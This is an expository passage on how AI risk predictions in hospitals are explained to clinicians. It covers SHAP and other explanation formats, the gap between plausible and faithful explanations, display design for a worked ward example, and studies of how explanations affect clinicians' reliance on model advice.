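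One cardiologist admitted, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", and seven of the participants were unsure at some point what the chart meant. Most found it intuitive after a brief explanation. They then asked for information the chart lacked, such as the normal range for each blood value. The length of a bar doesn't show whether a value is abnormal. Others wanted to see how the values had changed. One cardiologist said that a risk of 83% means little on its own, but that a tenfold rise would prompt an immediate call to the patient.

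The counterfactual table caused a more serious misunderstanding, with six participants reading its separate scenarios as one patient's results over time. There was also concern that the table might lead someone to give a transfusion just to raise the patient's haemoglobin. The two-value rule was quick to read, but ten participants thought it gave them too little information or nothing new.

Clinicians also want information that is not about the individual prediction. Five of the people Röber and colleagues interviewed asked, unprompted, about the model's background, including its training data and validation. The gynaecologists in the study by Schor and colleagues prioritised the reasons for using a tool over how it works, and wanted to know those reasons before the tool arrived. Three of the eight Dutch clinicians who discussed trust said that it comes automatically once a device has passed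 testing and certification, as it does with laboratory equipment. Their position is close to the view that a clinician needs a validated number and no explanation. A review of hospital studies, *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, found two studies in which participants wanted to understand the output but had no interest in the model.

### The clinician's list and the expert's checks

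The needs that recur across these studies overlap only partly with the AI expert's tests.

| Need | Clinician's question | Nearest check by the AI expert | What a list of attributions offers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certainty | How far can I rely on the 40%? | Calibration, uncertainty intervals | Nothing |
| Fit with clinical reasoning | Do these reasons make sense for her? | Faithfulness to the model | Reasons to compare with her own |
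| Timing | What has changed, and how long do I have? | Accuracy at a set time before the event | The change, if the baseline is her earlier record |
| What the model did not see | Does it know that her painkiller was late? | Missing inputs, patients absent from the training data | Nothing, because it covers only the inputs |
| What can be acted on | What should I check or do now? | None of the usual checks | A measurement to repeat, but no treatment effect |

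The hospital could meet some of these needs without explaining any prediction. Nine of the clinicians in Rahman's study wanted the tool to use information besides vital signs, such as medical history and, for children, the parents' concerns. Until it does, a fixed line on the screen could list what the model doesn't receive. For the woman on the surgical ward, that line might include pain and abdominal examination findings.

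Clinicians ask how certain a model is, but the model's stated confidence can mislead them. *Integrating Explainable AI in Medical Devices* (Alattal, Khoshravan Azar et al., 2025) describes workshops that the UK's medicines and devices regulator, the MHRA, held for clinicians, regulators and data scientists. All three groups saw the same outputs from models that predicted heart attacks in synthetic patient records. A neural network labelled two patients high risk with 97% "confidence", which was just its predicted probability, and it was wrong about one of them. Across the test data, only 43% of the patients it labelled high risk had had a heart attack. Seeing a number like that 97% may leave a clinician worse off than before, so an AI expert has to check its calibration first.

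The workshops also provide direct evidence that different readers want different things. The data scientists found the LIME charts simple, but the clinicians said the charts would take too long to interpret, especially when they had to work out how several features combined. The regulators had little interest in why the model made a particular prediction and cared more about whole-model rankings, which differed between the three models shown. The data scientists were bound to find the charts easier because they had produced them, but the same will be true in most hospitals, where the people who choose an explanation method usually already understand it.

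### When the wrong explanation sounds right

Two entries in the table, fit with clinical reasoning and faithfulness to the model, can conflict. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people and distinguishes it from faithfulness. A doctor can judge plausibility from her knowledge of medicine and the patient, but she needs the AI expert's tests to judge faithfulness.

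An explanation can be faithful but implausible. *Evaluating Explainability* gives the example of an image classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the background of the scan. A heatmap that highlights the background is faithful to this classifier, but looks implausible because it doesn't match an outline of the tumour. An AI expert would be glad to have found the fault. A doctor might conclude that the heatmap was broken, and a developer who wanted to satisfy users might replace it with one that highlighted the tumour.

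That replacement would be plausible but unfaithful, which *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* considers possibly the worst case. Suppose the ward model relies heavily on the time at which a nurse ordered a blood test, but a faulty explanation method attributes the prediction to breathing rate. The woman's doctor reads "fast breathing", sees that she is breathing fast, and trusts the 40% a little more. Examining her would not reveal the error. *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022) warns that such explanations can deceive users about how a model behaves.

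The interviews suggest that clinicians would welcome such an explanation. Twelve of the 14 people in Rahman's study linked their trust to how well the tool agreed with their own thinking, and one senior doctor preferred one method's list because it "fits with my ground truth". In the study by Haas and colleagues, ten of the 15 participants said the SHAP chart matched their clinical view, and eleven said it helped them trust the predictions. Nine responded favourably when asked what they could learn from it about the prediction's accuracy, though a SHAP chart contains no information about accuracy. The researchers built the model from 173 observations and consider it inadequate for clinical use. Two cardiologists had also checked beforehand that the example was clinically plausible, so we can't tell from the study how participants would have reacted to an explanation that looked wrong.

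There is still a good argument for plausibility. *Evaluating Explainable AI on a Multi-Modal Medical Imaging Task* (2022) treats both faithfulness and plausibility as clinical requirements, because a doctor who finds the reasons implausible can suspect an error in the prediction. This works if the explanation is faithful, but even then it is better for raising doubts about a prediction than for confirming it, because a plausible explanation shows only that the model used sensible information.

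The patient in the MHRA workshops' false alarm was over 75 and had atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), kidney disease and a previous stroke. These are clinically valid reasons to predict a heart attack, but the prediction was wrong. Clinicians can make the same mistake as a model for the same reasons. In a later pilot by Alattal and colleagues, eight other clinicians diagnosed ten synthetic patients and gave their reasons before seeing the model's output. Three of them wrongly rated a patient as high risk because of age and kidney disease, the same features that led the model to misclassify that patient.

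Conversely, the neural network correctly classified as low risk four patients whom most of the clinicians had rated as high risk. For two of them, six clinicians pointed to slightly raised cholesterol and erectile dysfunction, while the model gave more weight to the absence of angina. Someone who trusted the model only when it agreed with clinical reasoning would have rejected these correct predictions. Ten synthetic records can't show how often this happens, and the regulators noted that some of the "low-risk" patients might have had heart attacks after the data ended.

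The conflict affects how a hospital should choose an explanation method. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) points out that many measures of explanation quality check for agreement with prior knowledge, which is independent of the model. Asking clinicians which explanation they prefer has the same weakness. It is safer for AI experts to reject unfaithful methods first and for clinicians to choose among the rest. Some clinicians already distrust simple explanations. One person Röber and colleagues interviewed called simple feature scores almost "not believable" for complex decisions.

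### One profession, several readers

Clinicians also disagree with one another. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues (2025) asked five infectious disease specialists and five emergency doctors in Pavia, Italy, to review predictions of whether COVID-19 patients needed hospital care. For each patient, the doctors saw a SHAP chart, a small decision tree fitted around the case, and a Bayesian network, a readable model that links the features by their probabilities. The infectious disease specialists preferred SHAP in 72% of their reviews. The emergency doctors preferred it in 44% and the tree in 36%.

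Two of the doctors worked through their cases aloud, and both spent about 17 seconds on each SHAP chart and over 30 on each tree. The emergency doctor still liked the trees because they resembled the mental flowcharts that emergency doctors use. A doctor can therefore like a familiar design even if it takes longer to read and time is short.

Specialty explains only part of the variation. A pair of doctors with similar experience, one from each specialty, rated the explanations of each case, and no pair reached even moderate agreement on any of the three methods. With five people in each group, one doctor with strong preferences could also shift the percentages considerably.

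The doctors agreed with 86% of the predictions, although Bergomi and colleagues had deliberately made half of them wrong. Even if the doctors accepted all 50 correct predictions, they also accepted 36 of the 50 wrong ones. The study can't show whether the explanations caused this, because every prediction came with explanations and the correct cases always came first, which may have built trust. It does show that doctors can rate explanations as helpful while accepting many wrong predictions.

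Many researchers expect junior clinicians to need more explanation than senior ones. Rahman reports this too, but only two of the 14 participants raised experience as a reason for needing explanations, and only three of the 14 were junior. The example Rahman quotes is a senior nurse's opinion of what junior staff need. In Pavia, the more experienced doctors tended to agree with the model more often, which doesn't suggest that seniority protects against over-reliance.

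Experience with the tool may matter as much as experience in medicine. One gynaecologist imagined an interface that gives plenty of background at first and, after ten uses, shrinks it to a small question mark at the bottom of the screen, but said one colleague would always want the background. Specialists and generalists may also differ. A gynaecological oncologist told Schor and colleagues that specialists need less information than generalists and care more about the risk to the patient.

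The question was still open for ward models in mid-2026. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026), who include developers of eCARTv5, write that it remains unclear which types of explanation clinicians value most. The answer may vary from case to case even for the same doctor. Eight of the 15 participants in the German study wanted to combine several types, and one of the cardiologists suggested showing the SHAP chart by default and letting doctors click to open the counterfactuals when a case needed more detail.

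## Designing the display for a decision on one patient

Clinicians ask for more information than fits on one screen. A display with the reasons for a prediction, normal ranges, trends, the model's track record and everything the model missed would meet most of their requests, but few doctors would read it on a busy ward. The designer has to leave things out, most of which an AI expert would want to keep.

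### Two versions for the ward patient

Suppose an expert uses SHAP to explain the 40% prediction for the woman on the surgical ward. The baseline is 500 earlier patients two days after a bowel operation, whose average predicted risk was 4%. The software prints one line per input (the readings are invented):

| Input | Value | Attribution |
|---|---|---|
| rr_max_24h | 26 | +0.09 |
| o2_device | 2 | +0.08 |
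| sbp_delta_8h | −30 | +0.06 |
| rr_last | 26 | +0.05 |
| o2_flow | 6 | +0.05 |
| sbp_min_24h | 98 | +0.03 |
| rr_delta_8h | +8 | +0.02 |
| hr_last | 84 | −0.02 |
| all other inputs | | 0.00 |

The attributions add up to 0.36, and the baseline of 0.04 brings the total to 0.40. The input names match the database columns, so an AI expert who notices an odd value can trace it. A doctor would have to work out that "2" is the code for an oxygen mask and that three of the lines are about breathing.

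A clinician's version of the same explanation could look like this:

> Risk of dying on the ward or moving to intensive care within 24 hours: 40%
>
> At 8 a.m. today: 6%. Average for patients two days after bowel surgery: 4%.
>
> Her risk is above that average mainly because she is breathing fast and needs oxygen.
>
> | Reason | 4 p.m. | 8 a.m. | Scores 0 on NEWS | Effect on estimate |
> |---|---|---|---|---|
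> | Fast breathing | 26 a minute | 18 | 12–20 | Large |
> | Oxygen | 6 litres a minute, mask | None | None | Large |
> | Falling blood pressure | 98 systolic | 128 | 111–219 | Medium |
>
> Not used by the model: pain, abdominal examination, medicines given.
>
> Of 100 earlier patients with estimates near 40%, about 40 died on the ward or moved to intensive care.

The first line states exactly what outcome is being predicted because people guess wrongly when a display leaves it vague. *Design of an interface to communicate artificial intelligence-based prognosis for patients* describes a team building a display for people with advanced cancer. Some of the team's clinical and technical experts initially thought the model's output was expected survival, but it was a value for classifying risk.

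### Which features to show

The clinician's version shows three reasons instead of eight inputs and a remainder. *Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems*, a review of 16 studies, recommends listing features in order of the risk they add and leaving out very small contributions. The advice to leave out small contributions comes from only one of the studies, in which a clinician wanted those below 1% hidden unless the user clicked to see them.

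A short list is quicker to read, but its numbers may not add up. The three reasons contribute 16, 13 and 9 points, which would raise the risk from 4% to 42%. That total is 2 points too high because the list omits her normal heart rate, which lowers the risk. According to the review, clinicians were confused by negative percentages and by percentages that didn't sum to 100. Giving the sizes in words avoids both problems. The doctor can no longer see that breathing contributes slightly more than oxygen, but that difference might not hold if the calculation were run again.

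Leaving out 2 points does no harm, but if a feature had lowered her risk by 15 points, the display should show it. Listing only the features that raised her risk would make the prediction look better supported than it is.

Some clinicians would shorten the list by a different rule and keep only what they can change. One said of a history of hypertension, "You're not going to be able to do anything about that." But if age had contributed 15 points and the display hid it, the remaining reasons would wrongly seem to explain the whole prediction. Choosing a baseline of patients about her own age is a better way to keep age off the list. The rule would also keep the oxygen mask on the list because staff can remove it, even though doing so would harm her.

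### Clinical concepts or raw inputs

The clinician's version combines the three breathing inputs into one reason. The most direct support for this is *A qualitative research framework for the design of user-centered displays of explanations* (Barda, Horvat and Hochheiser, 2020). The researchers showed five draft SHAP displays to 21 nurses and physicians from a children's intensive care unit in Pittsburgh. The displays explained a model that used 146 inputs to predict death in hospital. Participants of every kind preferred related inputs to be grouped.

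Grouping hides some useful detail. "Blood pressure, 9 points" doesn't show that 6 of the points came from the fall since the morning and only 3 from the low reading itself. In Barda and colleagues' final design, a clinician can hover over a group to see its parts. They also reworded the parts, changing a label such as "Cr change from min > 0.35" to a statement that creatinine, a measure of kidney function, had increased since its lowest value.

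Concepts matter even more when the raw inputs are words. *CHiRPE* (Fong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses transcripts of interviews with people aged 12 to 30 to predict which of them are at high risk of psychosis. A standard SHAP chart lists single words from the interview. With clinicians' help, the researchers designed formats that organise the SHAP values by symptom, such as "ideas of guilt". They asked 28 psychiatrists, psychologists and trained research assistants to rate how easy each format was to interpret, from 1 to 5.

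| Format | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Bar chart of words | 2.18 |
| Transcript with words coloured by SHAP value | 2.50 |
| Bar chart of symptoms | 3.71 |
| Written summary of one symptom | 4.08 |
| Most influential sentence | 4.25 |
| Bar chart of symptoms with written summary | 4.32 |

The two bar charts show the same method in the same way, so most of the 1.5-point difference between them probably comes from replacing words with symptoms. The text formats all scored within a quarter of a point of each other, too close to choose between them. The symptom bars show average SHAP values, so they don't add up to the prediction, unlike the grouped reasons for the ward patient. An AI expert would still need the word-level values, because a model that relied on an irrelevant habit of speech could look sensible once the software had grouped the words under "ideas of guilt".

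The ward model would gain less from this change, since breathing rate is already a clinical concept. The 28 experts filled in a ten-minute questionnaire but didn't use the charts to assess any patients.

### Chart or text

The best-known experiment on format measured what physicians did as well as what they liked. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations. They decided on each written case, saw the system's advice, and then decided again. Each participant saw six cases in each of three formats: the result alone, the result with a SHAP chart, and the result with a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation.

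The study measured acceptance by weight of advice, which is 0 if a physician ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it completely.

| | Result only | Result and SHAP | Result, SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice, residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |
| Weight of advice, fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Weight of advice, faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Usability, all physicians (0–100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

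Weight of advice averaged about 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 across all the physicians. It rose from 0.43 to 0.83 in emergency departments but only from 0.48 to 0.58 in surgical departments, a rise that could easily be due to chance. The physicians also became more willing to use the system often, but their ratings of how much they had to learn before using it barely changed.

The third version kept the SHAP chart and added a written interpretation, so the experiment can't show how the interpretation would have done on its own or whether the chart contributed anything. The experiment also measured how far physicians accepted the advice, not whether their decisions were accurate. A display that gets physicians to move 0.7 of the way towards the advice instead of 0.5 helps patients when the advice is better than the physicians' own judgment and harms them when it is worse.

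Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, tried to separate the effects of an explanation's content and format. They explained cancer risks predicted by QCancer, a regression model for general practice, to 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Each explanation was a SHAP chart, an Occlusion-1 chart or Occlusion-1 text. Occlusion-1 is a simpler method than SHAP. It changes one feature at a time to its baseline value and reports how far the prediction moves. Participants rated how well they understood each explanation from 0 to 10.

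| | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

The public preferred text to a chart of the same numbers. The medical students, who more closely resemble clinicians, rated the two about equally, so the case for replacing charts with text is weaker for them. The comparison also left out SHAP in text, because the researchers could not think of a way to put a Shapley value into words that was both representative and easy to follow.

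Simple sentences can also be confusing. In one example, a 65-year-old woman has a 31.9% risk of cancer of the stomach or gullet. The Occlusion-1 text attributes about 31 points to difficulty swallowing, 29 to her age, 22 to indigestion, 18 to heavy smoking and 11 to loss of appetite, and subtracts 2 for her weight. Each statement is correct, but together they add up to about 108 points, far more than her risk. In the two-input model from earlier, the same method would give lactate 30 points and blood pressure 25, counting their combined effect twice.

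Rago and colleagues also tested whether people knew what the percentages meant by asking them to choose the correct meaning from four descriptions. Guessing would be right 25% of the time. The medical students were right about 24% of the time for SHAP and 39% for Occlusion-1, even though every explanation came with a note on how to read it. Yet 86% of the students could name the most important feature in at least three of four cases, so they could find the longest bar without knowing what its length measured. This is the main reason to write "large" and "medium" for the ward patient instead of 16 and 9 points.

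Many clinicians prefer written explanations when they choose between explanation methods. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, Hou and Wang (2025) showed 32 clinicians, most of them nurses, four kinds of explanation for a model that predicts death in hospital from admission notes. Fifteen preferred written reasons, and 12 preferred LIME, which highlighted influential words in the note. None preferred the highlights based on the model's attention weights, which often marked words such as "of" and "with". A separate language model wrote the reasons, so they may not describe how the prediction model worked. The researchers had also removed examples with obvious errors.

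Among participants who favored LIME, 75% expected to save considerable or significant time, compared with 67% of those who favored written reasons. One participant said, "Highlight saves time and we need that," but thought written reasons offered more depth when there was time to read them.

A much smaller test suggests that doctors need less text than other people. *ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) added either a generic description or text based on background information about the model and its features to SHAP charts for a model of liver disease. Five lay people's average rating of how well they understood rose from 1.55 with the chart alone to 2.64 with the generic description and 3.28 with the background-based text. Two doctors' average rating rose from 3.25 to 3.9 and 4.2. The doctors could already read the charts, saw only a marginal difference between the two kinds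 of text, and wanted the text short. Two doctors are too few to settle the question, but their view fits the hospital review, in which clinicians preferred tables or graphs to paragraphs for critical data.

One sentence above a table seems a sensible compromise for the ward. The two must agree, but they can easily end up giving different reasons. *Beyond Technocratic XAI* (2025) proposes a clinician's display with a SHAP bar chart and a sentence. The chart's top three reasons are a recent emergency visit, low sodium and high blood pressure, but the sentence lists "multiple prior readmissions" in place of high blood pressure. A doctor who noticed would wonder which to believe. Software can prevent this by filling in a sentence template from the first rows of the table.

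### The comparison patient

A display should show the baseline alongside the attributions. Rago and colleagues used a healthy 40-year-old of the patient's sex as the baseline and printed its value next to each feature, as in "age of 65 increased this risk by 28.743% (relative to age of 40)". This format is clear, but it repeats the comparison on every line, and the three decimal places suggest a precision that no risk model has.

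The ward display identifies the comparison group once, in the line about patients two days after bowel surgery. Their average risk of 4% also shows how unusual her 40% is. Clinicians told Barda and colleagues that a 40% risk worried them more if they knew the baseline was 2%, and they asked for the baseline to be shown more prominently. But comparing her with such similar patients obscures the effect of whatever they share. All of them have recently had bowel surgery, so the explanation attributes almost none of her risk to the operation, although it may be the first thing her doctor thinks of.

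In *An Explainable AI Application (AF’fective) to Support Monitoring of Patients*, five cardiologists in Kyoto favoured comparing a patient both with her own past and with other patients. The ward display makes both comparisons for the readings, but it measures all its "large" and "medium" effects against the 4% average. A doctor could easily assume that these effects explain the rise from 6% that morning. To explain that rise, the display would have to use the morning's record as the baseline.

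### Measured values, normal ranges and trends

The measured values let a doctor check the explanation against the patient. If the screen shows 26 breaths a minute and she counts 16, she has found an error in the data. Clinicians in Pittsburgh often used the plots of raw readings to investigate values that looked wrong.

Showing normal ranges meets the request that cardiologists made about the SHAP chart. Ranges from NEWS are useful because ward nurses already know them. However, a reading inside the normal range may still raise the predicted risk, either because the baseline patients had even better readings or because the model predicts higher risk when it occurs alongside another reading. Red can add to the confusion because SHAP charts commonly use it for anything that raises the prediction, while many hospital charts use it for abnormal results. The designer should pick one meaning and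 keep to it.

Extra information can also mislead readers about which data the model used. The hospital review describes a tool that scored the severity of COVID-19 from chest X-rays and displayed vital signs and laboratory results nearby. Physicians wrongly assumed that the score used these data too. The line on what the model did not use is meant to prevent this mistake. It takes up space on every patient's screen and soon becomes familiar enough to ignore, so it should list only the few omissions most likely to matter on that ward.

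Standard SHAP charts show a single moment, so they suit intensive care poorly. *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk* redesigned them for a model that used ten measurements over seven hours to predict whether a patient would soon need a breathing tube. The researchers drew three charts that combined the readings with their attributions over time: a bar chart, a heatmap and a force plot, which shows how features raise or lower the prediction. In an online survey, 206 clinicians judged the heatmap the most useful and the closest to how they work.

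All three charts showed time, so the survey didn't test whether adding time improves on an ordinary SHAP chart. A heatmap would also look sparse on a ward where nurses record vital signs every few hours. Two columns of readings show how the woman has changed since the morning in less space, although they can't show whether her breathing sped up gradually or all at once.

The trend in the risk itself may matter more than any of this. Clinicians told Barda and colleagues that a patient whose risk had been high for days might concern them less than one whose lower risk had just risen. The researchers left risk trends out of their final design because they were explaining single predictions. A display on the ward can include the earlier risk in a short phrase, such as "6% at 8 a.m."

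### Uncertainty

The display rounds the risk to a whole number. One cardiologist in the hospital review objected to a figure of 58.6% because the decimal implied an accuracy that there might be no evidence for. Rounding removes that impression, but it doesn't show the doctor how uncertain the estimate is.

One clinician in Hou and Wang's survey thought confidence levels would make the output much more trustworthy. The designer could show an interval for the woman, such as 15% to 65%, or the model's record with similar scores, as in the last line of her display. The record is easier to understand and can show that a model's high scores are usually wrong, but it describes a group rather than the individual patient.

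An interval is most useful when it changes the decision. If her doctor would call the intensive care team for any risk above 10%, the doctor would call them whether the display showed 40% alone or added an interval from 15% to 65%. For a patient with an estimate of 12% and an interval from 4% to 30%, the interval shows that the decision is close and that another examination is worthwhile. The software could therefore show intervals only when they cross a threshold for action. None of the format studies described above compared ways of showing uncertainty, so this rule is based on reasoning alone.

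### Where and when the explanation appears

A good display can still fail if it is in the wrong place. Clinicians in the hospital review wanted the tool inside the electronic health record, where they already work. Opening a separate program takes time. One person also imagined the "mental gymnastics" of interpreting an explanation at three in the morning.

Context from the record can also change what a prediction means. Clinicians in Pittsburgh gave the example of a high predicted risk driven by a low score on a coma scale. That score is alarming in most children but expected in one whom staff have sedated and paralysed. Barda and colleagues left treatments out of their display because they assumed the record would show them close by. For the ward patient, the record should show when she last had a painkiller.

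The woman's nurse will probably see the alert first. Nurses in the Pittsburgh groups wanted minimal, actionable information, including something to justify asking a physician to come. The physicians preferred displays they could explore. An alert with the current risk, the morning's risk and the single sentence would give the nurse enough to call a physician, and the table could open from the alert. Hiding the table keeps the alert short, but some people will never see the line about what the model did not use.

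Some systems calculate scores at fixed hours, before important results are available, so the display should show when the latest reading arrived. Explanations can also take time to generate. *ContextualSHAP* needed about 15 seconds per language model request, a long wait at the bedside unless the software prepares the text in advance.

### Tools that adapt to the reader

If one calculation can produce both of the woman's displays, software could choose between them. *ContextualSHAP* has one setting for general readers and another for experts in the field. The worked example used the general setting, so the two doctors may well have read text meant for general readers, and their lukewarm response does not show how doctors would judge the expert version.

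*ProfileXAI* (Corrales, Ferro Sánchez and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that runs SHAP, LIME and Anchors on each case, selects one of the three, and has a language model write up the result for a machine learning engineer, an expert in the field or a non-technical reader. On data about heart disease and thyroid cancer, a language model playing these readers gave average satisfaction ratings between 3.5 and 4.1 out of 5 for every combination of method and reader. This shows that the tool can produce three versions, but not that clinicians would prefer the one written for them.

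The tool also processed more text for the field expert than for the engineer. With SHAP on the thyroid data, it used about 3,600 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each expert explanation and about 1,400 for each engineer explanation. These counts include the language model's instructions and background material, so the explanations may be shorter. But doctors keep asking for less to read, so a tool that adapts to them should at least check the length of its explanations.

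Another approach gives everyone the same explanations and lets each person ask for what she needs. Barbu, Krjutškov and Uusküla (2026), in *Evaluating Conversational Explainability in Healthcare*, compared a chat assistant with a dashboard. Both explained the same heart disease model with SHAP and counterfactuals, and both let users change a patient's values. Five people with backgrounds in healthcare, from students to practising clinicians, tried both. They found the assistant easier to start with, while the dashboard let them see the whole model and the individual patient together. All three who gave interviews wanted a combination of the two.

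Participants also found that the assistant made it clearer when an answer applied only to one patient. On a screen that shows both levels, a hurried doctor could mistake the model's overall ranking for the reasons behind her patient's score. A shared design would be safer if it kept this ranking off the screen where a clinician decides about one patient, though an AI expert could still open it with a click.

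## Testing whether clinicians decide better

A doctor can like an explanation, interpret it correctly, and still make the same decision she would have made without it. Researchers test for this by giving clinicians cases with and without explanations and recording their decisions. In most of these experiments, the prediction changes decisions a good deal, and adding an explanation changes them little further. Explanations have also done little to stop clinicians from following wrong predictions.

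### How far the advice moves a clinician

Suppose the doctor treating the woman on the surgical ward first puts her risk of deterioration at 20%. She then sees the model's 40% and raises her own estimate to 35%. Weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that she has moved:

$$\text{WoA}=\frac{\text{first estimate}-\text{final estimate}}{\text{first estimate}-\text{advice}}=\frac{20-35}{20-40}=0.75$$

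If she had settled on 30%, halfway between the two, the result would be 0.5. The result can also be below 0 or above 1. A doctor who reacts against the model and drops to 15% scores −0.25, and one who goes past the model's estimate to 50% scores 1.5.

The formula works badly when the first estimate is already close to the advice. A doctor who starts at 39%, sees 40% and ends at 42% scores 3, although she has barely changed her mind. If she starts at exactly 40%, the formula divides by zero. Two studies handled this differently, so their averages are not strictly comparable. *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025), in which clinicians estimated how many weeks a pregnancy had lasted, excluded first estimates within a week of the model's. *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger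 and colleagues, 2023) excluded only exact matches and limited every score to between 0 and 1.

An average can also describe almost nobody's behavior. In the study by Laxar and colleagues, physicians ignored the advice completely in 30% of cases and moved a median of half the way toward it in the rest. The median weight of advice across all cases was 0.33, which corresponds to moving a third of the way.

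### When following the model is the right thing to do

Weight of advice measures how much the advice influenced the clinician, but not whether the clinician should have followed it. To judge that, Nicolson and colleagues check both whether the clinician moved closer to the model's estimate and whether that estimate was closer to the truth than the clinician's first one.

| | Model better than the clinician | Model no better than the clinician |
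|---|---|---|
| Clinician moved towards the model | Appropriate reliance | Over-reliance |
| Clinician did not move towards it | Under-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

A sonographer might first estimate a 30-week pregnancy at 26 weeks. If the model predicts 29 weeks, moving towards its prediction is appropriate and staying at 26 is under-reliance. Moving towards a prediction of 20 weeks would be over-reliance.

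This definition of over-reliance ignores how far the clinician moves and whether her answer improves. Suppose the correct answer is 30 weeks, she first says 28, and the model estimates 33. The model is further from the truth, so she ought to ignore it. If she moves to 30, she has the right answer, but the case still counts as over-reliance. Nicolson and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether following the model was justified, not whether it happened to improve her answer.

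The percentage of appropriate reliance also needs a reference point. If a model beats a clinician on 80% of images, she can score 80% by following it every time without looking at the images. A score of 70% would then mean that her attempts to tell good advice from bad had lowered her score.

Estimates of risk are harder to judge than estimates of the length of a pregnancy, because nobody can observe one patient's true risk. Suppose the ward patient's true risk is 40%. Six in ten patients like her will not deteriorate, and for them, a doctor who stuck to 20% will seem to have been right to ignore the model. Researchers therefore need many patients to judge whether doctors are right to rely on a risk estimate. Most avoid the problem by choosing tasks with a definite answer, such as a diagnosis.

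### Three conditions and some wrong advice

The study of the dementia dashboard could not separate the effect of the explanation from that of the prediction, because no clinician saw the prediction alone. A useful test needs three conditions: no AI, the prediction only, and the prediction with its explanation. The difference in results between the second and third conditions is the effect of the explanation.

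The test also has to include some wrong advice. Suppose clinicians are right in 70% of cases on their own, and either accept the advice or use their own judgment. A persuasive explanation with no useful information raises the share of advice they accept from 50% to 80%, whether the advice is right or wrong.

| | Clinicians accept 50% of the advice | Clinicians accept 80% of the advice |
|---|---|---|
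| Correct decisions when the advice is right | 85% | 94% |
| Correct decisions when the advice is wrong | 35% | 14% |

Researchers who tested only correct advice would see accuracy rise by 9 percentage points and might conclude that the explanation helped clinicians understand the model. When the advice is wrong, the same explanation lowers accuracy by 21 points. It therefore raises overall accuracy only if the advice is right more than 70% of the time, which is the clinicians' own accuracy. An explanation that merely persuades clinicians to follow the advice can improve average results when the model is good, so only cases with wrong advice show whether clinicians have become better at telling good advice from bad.

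Experiments include far more wrong AI advice than a hospital would tolerate, often in a third or half of the cases, because they would otherwise have too few errors to study. The results are informative for right and wrong advice separately, but their average doesn't predict what would happen on a ward.

### What explanations add on average

Nicolson and colleagues ran all three conditions. Sonographers usually date a pregnancy by measuring the fetal head on the scan and comparing it with a growth chart. Here, nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar had to estimate gestational age by eye, which they are not trained to do. They judged 65 images, first alone, then with the model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well, with at least a day between stages. The explanation showed parts of earlier scans that resembled parts of the new one.

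| | Alone | With prediction | With prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Estimates within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Confidence (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

Seeing the prediction cut clinicians' error by a third. Adding the explanation cut it by a further 1.4 days, but that could easily be chance, as could the small rises in reliance. Only confidence rose significantly with the explanation, so it left clinicians surer of estimates that were not clearly better. Everyone went through the stages in the same order, so practice may account for some of the changes.

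The first column shows that 35% of the clinicians' estimates already fell within the model's range before the clinicians had seen anything from the model. Agreement with a model is therefore a poor measure of its influence unless researchers know what clinicians would have said without it.

Clinicians also varied widely around this average. With explanations, the average error fell for six of the ten clinicians and rose for four. The changes were −7.1, −7.1, −5.9, −2.8, −1.1, −0.2, +0.4, +1.2, +4.4 and +4.6 days. A paired calculation gives a 95% interval for the average change from 4.5 days better to 1.7 days worse, so the study is too small to rule out either a worthwhile benefit or a slight harm.

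The clinicians' comments were just as mixed. One whose error fell by 7.1 days said that seeing which areas the model used improved trust and understanding. Another, whose error rose by 4.4 days, lost interest in the model's predictions and stopped revealing them. A third said that proof of the algorithm's accuracy would be "as much explanation as I need". That clinician's estimates always fell within the model's range, with and without explanations.

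Clinicians would have done best on this task by always deferring to the model. Its average error on its own was 9.4 days, compared with 14.3 days for clinicians using it. In the last stage, under-reliance was more than twice as common as over-reliance. A hospital that worries only about over-reliance could miss this loss of accuracy.

Laxar and colleagues tested explanations under time pressure. They gave 32 physicians at a Vienna hospital the paper charts of 59 critically ill patients and four hours to work through them. For each patient, a physician estimated the chance of survival with intensive care, saw a computed estimate, and then estimated again. The physicians believed they were using two AI systems, one with explanations and one without, but both gave the same estimate for each patient.

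The median weight of advice was 0.31 with the explanation and 0.35 without it, a difference small enough to be chance. In the study of blood orders before surgery, by contrast, physicians moved further towards the advice when they saw SHAP charts. The Vienna explanation was a sham graphic that listed real and invented factors, with values the researchers had generated at random. Some physicians questioned the factors. The result shows that an official-looking graphic does not automatically make advice more persuasive, but it is weak evidence of what an accurate explanation would do.

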